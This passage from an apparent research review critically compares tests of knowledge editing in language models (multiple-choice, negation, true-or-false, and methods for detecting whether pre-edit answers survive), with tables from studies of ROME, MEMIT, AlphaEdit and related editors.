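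This supports the finding that whether a model produces the new answer is a poor guide to whether it will choose that answer from a list. A fixed option order can't be the cause, and the old answers are known to be wrong. The agreement is only qualitative, because Huang and colleagues chart the scores for each format without printing the numbers, and their general statement also covers reworded and reversed questions. Editors do especially badly on reversed questions because they change a fact in one direction only.

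GRACE's result also shows why a failure to choose the target needs careful interpretation. A question that does not trigger the codebook should get the unedited model's answer, so if the score is lower than the unedited model's, the codebook must have interfered. It may have made the model write the target's name where the test required a letter or a "yes". The test would count this formatting error as a failure to choose the target.

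### Controls for a sound test

The easiest control is to ask every question twice, with the answer options in opposite orders. The test is quick, so a second pass adds very little time. The tester should compare the two replies to each question and count a preference only if the model picks the same answer both times. The tester should put questions where the model picks the same position both times in a separate group, and unusable replies in another.

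Extra wrong options help to show what happened to the old answer. With only two options, a model that has lost the old answer without learning the new one still has to pick one of them. With several unrelated alternatives, its choices should spread across the wrong options, but if the old answer survives, most of its choices should go there. *CaseEdit* (2025), which tests edits to commonsense knowledge in small models, uses the old answer, the new one and three unrelated options, with randomly assigned letters. The alternatives have to be plausible, because a model can easily rule out an option like Mount Everest as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, whatever it has stored.

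The tester should also test the unedited model on the same questions, as a baseline. If the tester scores only edits that passed exact match, each editor needs its own baseline on its own set of questions. Removing pairs in which the old answer and the target mean the same thing would also help.

None of these controls measures how often a model chooses the correct answer for a fact it learned in ordinary training. To measure that, the tester needs such facts that the unedited model already writes correctly, each paired with a plausible wrong answer. If the model chooses correctly for 95 percent of them, a rate of 42 percent for edited facts is a serious failure. If it chooses correctly for only 60 percent, much of the gap between writing and choosing is not due to editing. The comparison would be fairest if the ordinary facts had likelihood margins similar to those of the edited facts, which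 may be smaller. Testing the edited model on the same ordinary facts would then show how much the editing had damaged its multiple-choice ability.

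## Negation, true-or-false and verification questions

Testers can also probe an edit without showing the model both answers. They can add "not" to the prompt and see whether the model stops writing the edit target, or state the target as a fact and ask the model whether it is true. Liu and colleagues used both tests in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* and concluded that editing methods probably exploit shortcuts in the model instead of giving it new knowledge.

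They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine editors, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in batches of 100. All nine, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, follow ROME in attaching the new answer to the subject's name. The nine did not include RLEdit and UltraEdit, which work differently and barely changed the model's choices in the multiple-choice test.

### Four pairings of edit and test

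For the actress Danielle Darrieux, the ordinary edit trains on "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and the ordinary test gives the model the same sentence without its last word. Liu and colleagues made a negated version of both, with "is not" in place of "is", and ran all four combinations. They counted how often the model wrote the whole target. For AlphaEdit on Llama, the percentages were:

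| Edit | Test prompt | Should the model write "English"? | ZsRE | CounterFact | MQuAKE | Wiki-CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is English | is … | yes | 94.2 | 95.6 | 91.4 | 65.4 |
| is English | is not … | no | 87.5 | 73.1 | 53.4 | 4.2 |
| is not English | is not … | it may | 93.6 | 96.0 | 89.8 | 64.2 |
| is not English | is … | no | 86.8 | 83.0 | 73.2 | 36.2 |

On ZsRE, adding "not" to the test prompt lowered the score by less than seven points. ZsRE's prompts are questions, so the "not" presumably went inside the question. The other editors gave similar results. After edits by each of the nine editors, Llama produced the target on 83 to 89 percent of the negated ZsRE prompts and 67 to 77 percent of the negated CounterFact prompts.

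The paper states that all nine editors collapse entirely on all four datasets, but its figures for Wiki-CounterFact contradict this. This dataset also uses false targets, such as the claim that Carl Sagan worked for the BBC. After ordinary edits with any of the editors, Llama produced the target on at most 8.2 percent of the dataset's negated prompts. The paper describes these scores as usually higher than those on the other datasets, but they are far lower. The edits were also weaker on this dataset, where AlphaEdit reached only 65.4 percent on the ordinary prompts, and adding "not" may more easily change an answer that an edit has only weakly established.

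### The shortcut account and overfitting

Liu and colleagues compare editing with adversarial attacks, in which an almost invisible change to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Attackers and editors both look for the smallest change that produces the desired output, and neither has any reason to prefer a change that respects meaning. The researchers suggest that the edit ties "Darrieux" directly to "English", and that the words in between hardly matter.

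The design of these editors makes this plausible. They change the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so its state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit therefore makes the same change in both cases, and any difference in the answer depends on how the model handles the words that follow.

Other researchers had already found that edits leak into questions about the same subject. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, call the problem editing overfit: the edited model gives the target too much probability on questions that mention the subject or the relation but have a different answer. They built a benchmark, EVOKE, to measure it. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, for example, the model should still know when Microsoft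 was founded and who founded Amazon. These are the results for GPT-J, in percent:

| Model | Other questions about the subject: average probability of the target | Right answer more probable than the target | Same question about other subjects: average probability of the target | Right answer more probable than the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.6 | 80.4 | 0.3 | 84.3 |
| ROME | 54.2 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 79.6 |
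| MEMIT | 33.5 | 17.7 | 1.0 | 82.1 |
| MEND | 12.1 | 33.8 | 13.3 | 53.1 |

ROME and MEMIT did little harm to answers about other subjects, but on other questions about the same subject, the edit's target answer usually scored higher than the right answer. MEND, which doesn't single out the subject's name, did harm in both cases.

The pattern also appears in models newer than GPT-J. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with MEMIT. The edit's target beat the right answer on 70 to 75 percent of other questions about the same subject, and on 18 to 21 percent of questions about other subjects. The second range is close to the rate for the unedited GPT-J.

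EVOKE's result is better evidence for the shortcut account than the negated prompts are, because each question has a definite right answer and the unedited GPT-J usually ranks that answer above the target. But it supports only part of the account, because EVOKE's questions replace the relation, while the negated prompts keep it and add one word. A model could properly connect Darrieux, mother tongue and English, pass EVOKE's test, and still respond to negated prompts as if "not" weren't there.

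The two failures may well have different causes. Zhang and colleagues also developed a remedy called Learn the Inference (LTI), which trains the edited model to process the question as the unedited model would with the new fact in its prompt. On GPT-J, LTI cut the target's average probability on other questions about the subject from 33.5 to 20.0 percent for MEMIT and from 54.2 to 10.2 percent for ROME. But when Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT on Llama, the edited model produced the target on 66.9 percent of the negated CounterFact prompts with LTI and 69.4 percent without it.

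Ye and colleagues give a more general reason to expect shortcuts. A model can satisfy the edit request either by learning the fact or by writing "English" whenever Darrieux comes up, so its behavior on other prompts depends on the editor's design and the model's existing abilities.

They draw a more hopeful conclusion from this than Liu and colleagues do. When they used recent models as ordinary chatbots, edits made with the same classic editors often carried over well to complex questions, and more so in more capable models. They attribute this to working through a question in steps, which lets a model first recall the edited fact and then combine it with others. Tests that require an immediate answer don't allow this.

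### Unedited models also ignore "not"

The negated prompts have two weaknesses as a test. First, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" has no single right ending. After the edit, "Italian" and "French" are both acceptable and only "English" is wrong, so the tester can count how often the model answers "English" but can't score a correct answer. Second, Liu and colleagues don't report how often a model makes the same error with unedited facts.

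Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide something close to that baseline in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They added a negation to questions that unedited models had answered correctly, then checked whether the answer changed. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its original answer in 86.5 percent of cases on unfinished sentences from RippleEdits, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", and in 56.7 percent on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Even Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model, repeated its original answer in about 40 percent of cases across all their datasets.

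Edited facts don't look very different from unedited ones under negation. Assuming the edited Llama wrote the target on a negated prompt only where it also wrote it on the plain one, it repeated AlphaEdit's targets under negation in 93 percent of those cases on ZsRE, 76 percent on CounterFact and 58 percent on MQuAKE. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different versions of Llama, different facts and different ways of matching answers. Still, most of the failure on negated prompts could be the model's usual trouble with "not".

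Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Editing makes the target very probable, so we would expect many repetitions from this effect alone. The effect would also fit the low scores on Wiki-CounterFact, where the edits were weaker.

The last row of the table of pairings is harder to explain away. There the edit denied that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, which is consistent with the fact the model already stored. Yet when given a plain test prompt, the edited model wrote the target ("English" in this example) in 83.0 percent of CounterFact cases. A missed "not" in the test prompt cannot explain this, because the prompt contains none, and an unedited model rates CounterFact's targets as unlikely. So the edit installed the claim it was supposed to deny. This happened even on Wiki-CounterFact, in 36.2 percent of cases. Ordinary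 training on negated sentences might have a similar effect, which Liu and colleagues did not test, but the result shows that the meaning of the training sentence has little influence on what these editors change.

*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to edit 1,000 negated statements into a model. The model's performance on negated text improved only slightly.

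A fairer test would measure how much "not" shifts the balance between the two answers. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for unedited models in *How Language Models Process Negation*, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one on only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97 percent of the positive ones. Yet adding "not" shifted the balance toward the correct answer in at least 95 percent of cases. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the failure to attention in the later layers, which brings back words associated with the negated concept. When they disabled this attention in Llama-3.1, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent.

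The same idea would work for edits. Let $m(x)$ be the likelihood margin of "English" over "French" on the plain prompt, and $m(x_{\neg})$ the margin on the negated one. In the unedited model, "not" should count against "French", which gives

$$m(x_{\neg}) > m(x).$$

If the edit has changed the fact, "not" should count against "English" instead, and the inequality should reverse. A pure shortcut that makes "English" more likely whenever the name appears would raise both margins without reversing the inequality.

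Liu and colleagues don't report margins, but they do report how often the target was more probable than the old answer, as in CounterFact's own scoring. With AlphaEdit on Llama, adding "not" to the prompts lowered this share from 99.4 to 94.6 percent on CounterFact and from 92.4 to 78.2 percent on Wiki-CounterFact. We would expect a drop if the model had accepted the new fact, though any extra word might weaken an edit a little.

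### Judging the new fact true or false

In the second test, the prompt casts the model as a strict fact-checker and instructs it to reply with only "True" or "False". It then states the edited fact, for example "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." The table compares how often the model wrote the target with its score on this test, in percent:

| Model | Editor | ZsRE: written | ZsRE: judged true | CounterFact: written | CounterFact: judged true |
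|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 96.5 | 48.8 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 82.4 | 47.3 | 86.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 95.4 | 64.4 | 98.2 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 70.9 | 95.6 | 76.5 |

Liu and colleagues report the Qwen results in the main text and the Llama results in an appendix. For most editors the drops are smaller on Llama than on Qwen, but on MQuAKE they are larger for all nine. Llama edited with MEMIT produced 96.7 percent of the MQuAKE targets but scored only 32.8 percent on the judgements. Llama edited with AlphaEdit showed no drop on Wiki-CounterFact, producing 65.4 percent of the targets and scoring 65.8 percent on the judgements. It also scored 76.5 percent on CounterFact, the highest of the nine editors on Llama, which fits AlphaEdit's strong Llama result in the multiple-choice test.

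Every statement in the test contains the edit target, so the expected answer is always "true". The appendix describes no matching false statements. If the instruction to be strict, or the editing itself, makes a model more likely to answer "false", its score drops regardless of what it has learned about Darrieux. A bias toward "true" would raise the score. This may have happened with EMMET, another of the nine editors, when it was used to edit Qwen on MQuAKE. The edited model produced only 38.2 percent of the targets but scored 74.1 percent on the judgements, while every other editor scored below 17 percent.

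Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that a test with only correct statements can greatly overstate an improvement. They had GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model, judge correct and altered statements about stock-market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When they raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, the share of correct statements it accepted rose from 71 to 91 percent, but the share of altered statements it rejected fell from 54 to 43 percent.

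The way Liu and colleagues select statements also lowers the score. They drop a statement if the model didn't answer "true" or "false" before the edit, or if it answered "true" both before and after. The score is then

$$\frac{n_{F \to T}}{n_{F \to T} + n_{F \to F} + n_{T \to F}}$$

where $n_{F \to T}$ is the number of statements the model judged false before the edit and true after it, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A statement that the model accepted from the start can only hurt. If the model still accepts it, it disappears from the count, and if the model now rejects it, it counts as a failure.

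Suppose the model accepted 400 of 1,000 statements before editing. After editing, it accepts 360 of those 400 and 360 of the other 600. That is 72 percent of all the statements, but the formula gives 360 out of 640, or 56 percent. The effect could be considerable on ZsRE, where most targets are true, and should be smaller on CounterFact, where the targets are false.

The rule does partly make up for the missing baseline, because every success is a statement that the model rejected before the edit. MEMIT's score of 37.3 percent on CounterFact therefore means that it reversed the model's response to more than a third of the statements that counted. To find out how many of these reversals were specific to the edited fact, a tester would also have to present the old answer (such as "French") and an unrelated one (such as "Italian"). The model has learned something only if it accepts "English"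 more often than "Italian", for example 37 percent of the time compared with 3 percent.

### Models that accept both answers

In their main experiments, Davidson and colleagues do ask models about the old answer. They invented 150 facts so that no model could have seen them before. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten training sentences for each fact, 1,500 in all, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. They fine-tuned all the weights in the ordinary way instead of using an editor. Once a model had learned the facts, they replaced the answer in every sentence and continued training.

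The models reasoned before each reply and judged each answer twice, once when asked whether it was correct and once when asked whether it was incorrect. A model that always replied "True" would therefore get one of the two questions wrong.

After the edit, the models wrote the new answer and almost stopped writing the old one. But when they had to judge each answer separately, they accepted the new one and still accepted the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state. They show it in a chart without giving the rates, so it is hard to tell how often it happened.

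A model can judge both the old and new answers true because the two verification questions are separate prompts, each with its own probabilities for "True" and "False". It can give "True" a probability of 0.95 after both, whereas when it writes an answer, the probabilities of the old and new answers can't add up to more than 1. None of the new training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong, so nothing in training pushed the model to reject it.

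Some of this acceptance may not be an error. A disease can have two cures, and teaching a model the second doesn't make the first wrong. Accepting both answers is a contradiction only when a fact allows just one, as with a person's birthplace.

The study's controls are also incomplete. Davidson and colleagues checked that the models did not start accepting Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, and the models' accuracy on such questions hardly changed. But the researchers did not ask whether another imaginary drug cures the imaginary disease, because they thought that question had no clear answer. The study therefore does not show whether the models remembered the old answer in particular or would have accepted any invented name.

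They looked for the same effect in commercial models with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in which only one song can hold a given rank. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had to reject false claims about which song held a rank in a given week. Some claims named a random top-ten song, and others named the song that held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. The odds of a correct rejection were about 40 percent lower for the second kind. Part of this effect is probably just confusion between nearby dates, which makes it weaker evidence about updating. Gemini confused a week with later weeks about as readily as with earlier ones, and a later song can't be an old answer that the model failed to discard.

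Together with Liu and colleagues' results, the fine-tuning experiments also suggest that editing produces an unusual kind of learning. When Davidson and colleagues first taught their invented facts, every model could verify a fact before it could write the answer. Edited models often write the target answer but judge it false. One likely reason is that training on ten different sentences teaches a fact more broadly than editing with a single prompt, but the invented facts also had no old answer to compete with at that stage.

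### Why judging and choosing can disagree

Davidson and colleagues borrow a useful distinction from research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as triples. Ranking one candidate above another takes only a comparison, while judging a single candidate true or false takes a threshold. Let $s(y)$ stand for how strongly the model supports answer $y$. In a multiple-choice test it picks the target if

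$$s(y_{new}) > s(y_{old}),$$

but in a true-or-false test it accepts the target if $s(y_{new}) > \delta$, where $\delta$ is the level of support it needs before it answers "true". With an invented threshold of 2, the tests can combine in these ways:

| Support for the old answer | Support for the target | Verdict on the old answer | Verdict on the target | Choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
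| 1 | 4 | false | true | target |
| 3 | 4 | true | true | target |
| 4 | 3 | true | true | old answer |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | false | false | target |

Whether a model accepts the target doesn't show whether it prefers the target to the old answer, because it may accept both or reject both. The two verdicts show which answer the model prefers only when it accepts one and rejects the other. Even then, the inference can fail in real models, because putting both answers in one prompt can change how strongly the model supports each.

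In an example from *The Future of Facts*, GPT 5.4 wrote the right score for basketball games from around 2013 half the time, accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of altered ones. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if two people disagreed about a result and one of them was right, the model would accept only the right score in about 70 percent of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4 percent, both in about 10 percent and neither in 17.6 percent. The calculation multiplies the rates for correct and altered scores, so it assumes that the model's errors on the two are independent. If that is roughly right, separate judgements would leave more than a quarter of these disputes unsettled, while a forced choice would produce an answer in all of them.

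So MEMIT's 37.3 percent on CounterFact can't be compared with a target selection rate as if both measured preference. In the remaining cases, Qwen may still have favored the old answer, such as French, or it may have favored the target, such as English, too weakly to call it true. A tester could help distinguish these cases by recording the probability of "true" for each answer's statement instead of the one-word verdict. If the model applies the same threshold to both statements, comparing the probabilities removes the threshold's effect and shows which answer the model supports more, without putting both answers in the same prompt.

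## Whether the old answer survives in the model

An edited model could choose "John Russell Hind" in every multiple-choice test and still have "Aubert" stored in its weights. Researchers have looked for the old answer by adding text to the prompt, editing the same fact several times, and deleting parts of the edited weights. In many of these tests the prompt itself contains the old answer, so the model may just be copying it from there.

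### Passages for and against the edit

Gu and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test with a background passage in the prompt. For 14 Irene, one passage was the unedited model's own text about Aubert and a radioactive isotope. DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, wrote the other three. One described Hind's discovery of the asteroid, one was about a Scottish country house, and one credited a third person, the German astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding. The target selection rates after 1,000 edits, in percent, were:

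| Passage | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Supports the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Supports the target | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Irrelevant | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

When the passage supports the old answer, AlphaEdit's rate falls from 79.4 to 5.9 percent, below the unedited model's 14.0 percent. When the passage supports the target, AlphaEdit's model also picks the target more often than the unedited model does. If these figures come from the two-option version, AlphaEdit's model picks the passage's answer about 94 percent of the time in both cases, compared with 86 and 88.5 percent for the unedited model. The edits may have made the model more likely to pick whichever answer the passage names, which would explain the low rate without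 a stored "Aubert".

The passages for the old answer also had an advantage, because Gu and colleagues kept a question only if the unedited model repeated its old answer when given them.

For RLEdit and UltraEdit, most of the drop comes from adding any text. An irrelevant passage roughly halves the unedited model's rate, and a passage supporting Aubert lowers it only 3.6 points more than an irrelevant one does. That further drop is 6.0 points for RLEdit and 5.5 for UltraEdit, but 63.5 for AlphaEdit. Gu and colleagues conclude that editing makes a model more sensitive to passages supporting either answer, even when the edit has failed. In this table, that is true only of AlphaEdit. The gap between the two kinds of supporting passage is 87.6 points for AlphaEdit and 74.5 for the unedited model, and slightly smaller for RLEdit and UltraEdit than for the unedited model.

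The passages about Harding are more informative because they name neither option, so they give the model no reason to believe in Aubert. They still lower AlphaEdit's rate to 53.6 percent. The old answer may return once something casts doubt on the new one. The model may instead be guessing, because if it accepts the passage, both options are wrong and it might pick each about half the time. When the model could also answer "uncertain", it did so much more often after reading these passages, which fits guessing better.

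### Editing a fact back and forth

Gu and colleagues also edited the same 1,000 facts three times. The first round installed the usual targets, such as Hind. The second replaced them with false answers, such as Harding, and the third put the first targets back. After each round, the model had to choose between the latest target and its original answer. The target selection rates without a passage, in percent, were:

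| Editor | Round 1 (Hind) | Round 2 (Harding) | Round 3 (Hind again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

After the second round, the model went back to the old answer on many questions, though neither round of editing had installed it. With AlphaEdit, the model would still have chosen the old answer on about 43 percent of the questions in the two-option version. If the first round had erased "Aubert", there would be little reason for the model to choose it over "Harding".

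The low rates for RLEdit and UltraEdit are weaker evidence because Harding is a false answer, and an unedited model would probably choose a false name less often than the true one. Gu and colleagues don't report how often it chooses the false one, so 8 percent could be close to the rate before any editing.

The first and third rounds have the same targets, so they are easier to compare. AlphaEdit scores 56.8 percent in the third round, almost 23 points below its first-round score. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to traces that conflicting edits leave in the weights. But the model has received 3,000 edits by the third round, compared with 1,000 in the first, and general damage from repeated editing could have the same effect. Suresh and Hariharan found AlphaEdit stable up to 3,000 edits on conventional scores, though a multiple-choice test might detect damage earlier. Replacing the second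 round with 1,000 edits to unrelated facts would distinguish between the two explanations.

The loss also depends heavily on the prompt. With an irrelevant passage, AlphaEdit's rate falls only from 69.4 percent in the first round to 64.6 in the third. Between the same rounds, the rate rises with each of the other three kinds of passage. Even with passages supporting the old answer, it rises from 5.9 to 13.5 percent. If conflicting edits had left a lasting trace of the old answer, we would expect these passages to bring it out more strongly, not less.

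After three rounds of editing, UltraEdit's model is within about one point of the unedited model in all five conditions, so the editing had almost no effect on its choices.

### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Much shorter additions to the prompt can also undo an edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. In their example, the edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The added text is a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that contains it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

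They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with up to seven editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On prompts from CounterFact, the old answer came back between 29 and 79 percent of the time, depending on the model, the editor and the added text. The same edits scored at least 92 percent on the conventional probability comparison.

Xie and colleagues built the test by editing facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only the prompts that brought the old answer back. This left 1,011 prompts from CounterFact and 469 from ZsRE. The paper doesn't give the number they started with, so readers can't use these rates to work out how common such failures are in general.

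AlphaEdit's results are stronger evidence because AlphaEdit was not used to choose the prompts. Llama edited with AlphaEdit returned to the old answer after 73 percent of the Wikipedia summaries, compared with 55 percent when edited with ROME, even though the choice of prompts put ROME at a disadvantage.

All three kinds of added text contain the old answer, so a model could copy it from the prompt without having it stored. A tester could check this by naming other answers in the same way. Let $r(y)$ be the share of edits after which the model gives answer $y$ when the added text names $y$. What matters is then the difference

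$$r(y_{old}) - r(y_{other}),$$

where $y_{other}$ is an equally plausible answer that the model has never given. If "Is Barack Obama the President of the U.S.?" produced "Barack Obama" as often as the original question produced "Joe Biden", the difference would be zero and the result would be evidence of copying only. Xie and colleagues don't include this comparison.

### Where the old answer comes from inside the model

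Xie and colleagues also traced how the old answer returns. They ran each edited model on the plain prompt, then again with the added text in front. Next, they repeated the first run but replaced the internal state at one token in one layer with the state from the second. If this changes the answer, the added text acts at least partly through that state.

Replacing the state mattered at two token positions. Replacing it in early layers at the last token of the subject's name lowered the target's probability. Replacing it in late layers at the last token of the prompt had a larger effect and made the old answer more probable than the target.

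They then used a technique called the logit lens to read the states in between. A model normally converts only its final internal state into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier state $h$,

$$P_{LL}(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)_t,$$

where $W_U$ is the model's output matrix and $t$ is a token. At the subject's name, the added text made the target less probable in roughly layers 5 to 15, but the old answer still ranked below it. So in the early layers the added text weakens the new answer without restoring the old one.

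Some attention heads in the late layers help bring back the old answer. An attention layer has several heads, each of which moves information between token positions in its own way. Xie and colleagues selected the heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1 under the logit lens, and set their output to zero. The old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points, and the target's rose by 3 to 14. The effect was largest for MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the old answer fell from 57.5 to 32.4 percent and the target rose from 12.2 to 26.1. But the old answer remained more likely than the target in all six combinations of model and editor they tested, so these heads account for only part of its return.

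Xie and colleagues also split each head's output into separate directions using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique. Removing the 10% of directions that contributed most to the old answer lowered its probability by 8 to 13 percentage points. They conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge. But a head also needs a direction for "Joe Biden" to copy the name from the prompt, so the experiment shows how the old answer reaches the output without showing whether it came from memory or from the added text.

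Their experiment on unlearning is less open to this objection. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget 50 famous people, one at a time, then searched for a string of characters that made the model answer questions about them again. Such a string doesn't have to spell out the answer. The search succeeded for 50 questions about 26 of the people, and removing the selected directions from the late heads again made the old answers less probable. But the search targeted those answers, so the string may have supplied some of the information.

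Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked at what happens when an edit succeeds. They split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, then measured how each contribution changed:

$$\Delta C_{\ell,c}(y) = C^{\text{edit}}_{\ell,c}(y) - C^{\text{base}}_{\ell,c}(y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $c$ is the part of the layer and $y$ is the answer. In GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most of the gain for the target. Both parts contributed less to the old answer than before, which Cao and colleagues describe as suppression. Their contributions would also fall if the edit had erased the old answer, so this measurement can't distinguish suppression from erasure.

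The two studies are consistent, even though late attention seems to help the old answer in one and the new answer in the other. Attention moves information from earlier positions to the end of the prompt. After an edit, the subject's name holds the new answer, so attention moves that answer to the end. When the added text contains the old answer, attention can move that too.

### Answers that vary after a single edit

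Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (a different Gu), measured how much a model's answers vary before and after a single edit. They asked each question in six wordings and sampled five replies to each, then turned every reply into a vector that represents its meaning. If $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector for reply $i$ to wording $j$, and $\bar{h}^{(j)}$ is the average for that wording, the two kinds of variation are

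$$U_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big\|h_i^{(j)} - \bar{h}^{(j)}\big\|, \qquad U_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j<k}\big\|\bar{h}^{(j)} - \bar{h}^{(k)}\big\|.$$

The first is the spread of replies to the same wording, and the second is the average distance across the 15 pairs of wordings. Total uncertainty is their mean.

Uncertainty rose in every tested combination of model, editor and dataset, by between 12 and 87 percent. With AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, it rose by 31 percent on ZsRE. Each test involved only one edit, so damage from later edits can't have caused the rise.

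If the old and new answers were competing inside the model, its replies would probably alternate between them and the variation would rise. But the measure records only how far apart the replies are, so differences in style, length or irrelevant detail would also raise it. The study had 30 replies to each question before and after the edit, and counting how many contained the old answer would have shown which explanation was right.

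The results for IKE suggest that the cause of the higher uncertainty isn't necessarily in the weights. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt along with examples and leaves the weights unchanged, yet uncertainty on ZsRE rose by 40 percent, nearly as much as the 44 percent for ROME on the same model. The paper wrongly lists IKE among methods that update parameters.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues compared their measure with human ratings on 20 main questions and found that editors that raised uncertainty more also had lower ratings after editing. But ROME's ratings were already about a point lower than the other two editors' before any edit, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings also fell by more points with MEMIT than with ROME, although uncertainty rose more with ROME. The comparison covers only three editors, so it is weak evidence for or against the measure.

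### Removing an edit from the weights

A more direct approach is to disable the edit and see whether the old answer returns. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, did this for ROME and MEMIT by deleting a small part of the edited matrix. If $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix, the pruned matrix is

$$\hat{W} \odot K, \qquad k_{ab} \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $K$ is a mask of the same size and the multiplication is entry by entry. Wherever the mask is 0, the weight becomes 0. It doesn't go back to its value before the edit.

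They trained one mask for each combination of editor and model, using 3,000 CounterFact edits for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. Training pushed the likelihood margin down to −3 or lower, which makes the old answer at least 20 times as probable as the target. It also penalised removing more than a tenth of the matrix and moving the model's predictions away from those of the unedited model. Holmov and colleagues then applied the mask to edits of other facts:

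| Editor | Model | Share of matrix removed | Old answer more probable than target | Top prediction same as unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

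Before pruning, the old answer was more probable than the target for at most about 7 percent of the edits. MEMIT spreads its change over several layers, but pruning just one of those layers reversed most of its edits.

This is the best evidence that the old answer survives, because the prompt does not include it and the mask was not trained on the test facts. The training and test facts came from the same ten relations, so the mask could have learned which answers are common for each relation. But on ten other relations, the ROME mask still reversed 77 percent of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59 percent on Llama.

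Damage to the layer alone doesn't explain the result either. Removing whole columns of the matrix, chosen by their size or by how active they were, reversed 90 percent of edits only when almost the entire matrix was gone. The trained masks also did fairly little harm. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after ROME edits, and pruning lowered it to 25.7.

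The Llama figures should be read with caution because the probabilities are so low. Before editing, Llama-3.2 gave the old answers an average probability of only about 0.000025, and after ROME it gave the targets about 0.0002. At these levels the model would hardly ever write either answer, and a reversal means only that one very improbable answer has become more probable than another. The probabilities may be this low because the test split the answers into tokens in an unusual way. The GPT-2 XL results are easier to interpret, with averages of 0.045 for the old answers and 0.87 for the targets after ROME.

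Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. In GPT-2 XL, ROME makes the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal, and attention in later layers then contributes far more than usual. The mask removes both effects. After the edit, the later feed-forward layers still behave much as they did before, which suggests they still process the original fact.

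They also tried making new ROME edits with the mask already in place, and the success rate dropped from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that ROME depends on the masked weights. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison, since a layer missing a tenth of its weights may be harder to edit whichever weights are missing.

They did not test AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit, so the result doesn't cover any of the editors in Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test. AlphaEdit is built on MEMIT and may well behave the same way. RLEdit and UltraEdit change different matrices and compute their updates differently, so there is less reason to expect the same result from them.

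### What survival proves

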